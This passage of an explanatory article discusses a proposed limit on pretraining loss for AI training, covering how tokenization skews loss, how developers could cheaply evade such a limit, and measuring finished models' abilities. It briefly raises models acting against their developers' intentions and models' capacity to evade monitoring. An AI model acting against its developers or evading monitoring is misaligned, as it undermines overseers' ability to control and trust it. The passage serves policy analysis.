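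The developers would first have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses are 0.70 and 0.54, and the second model appears to be far past the limit. Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that such adjustments are easy.

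The choice of text could matter too, since a developer might improve its biology data without lowering its loss on code. Ivanov was somewhat reassured that open-weight models' losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated. But nobody had a reason to manipulate those losses. Under a limit, a developer could leave out text that resembles the reference sample, or make its model worse at predicting some trivial feature of it. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan raises the same problem and thinks this kind of evasion would cost developers almost nothing.

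Kaplan's other main objection is that a limit on pretraining loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he believes could make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions. The limit would also stop some less capable models before more capable ones. GPT-4.5 is less capable than o3 but would hit the limit sooner because its loss is lower. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that labs could spend the pause finding better ways to train.

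Ivanov's results suggest that, if open-weight models are a good guide, progress would continue at about half its current speed (95% interval 35% to 75%) even if a limit stopped loss from falling any further. Ivanov considers half speed better than nothing. However, the estimate describes a period when companies were free to improve pretraining. If a limit pushed the money and talent used for pretraining into post-training, progress could be faster than this.

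Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements, and Kaplan wants to track the abilities of finished models, their capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring finished models would cover the data gains that a loss limit misses. In the s1 experiment, for example, training on a thousand worked solutions greatly improved a model's mathematics but used far too little compute to matter for any threshold. Because that training came after pretraining, it would not have changed the base model's loss.
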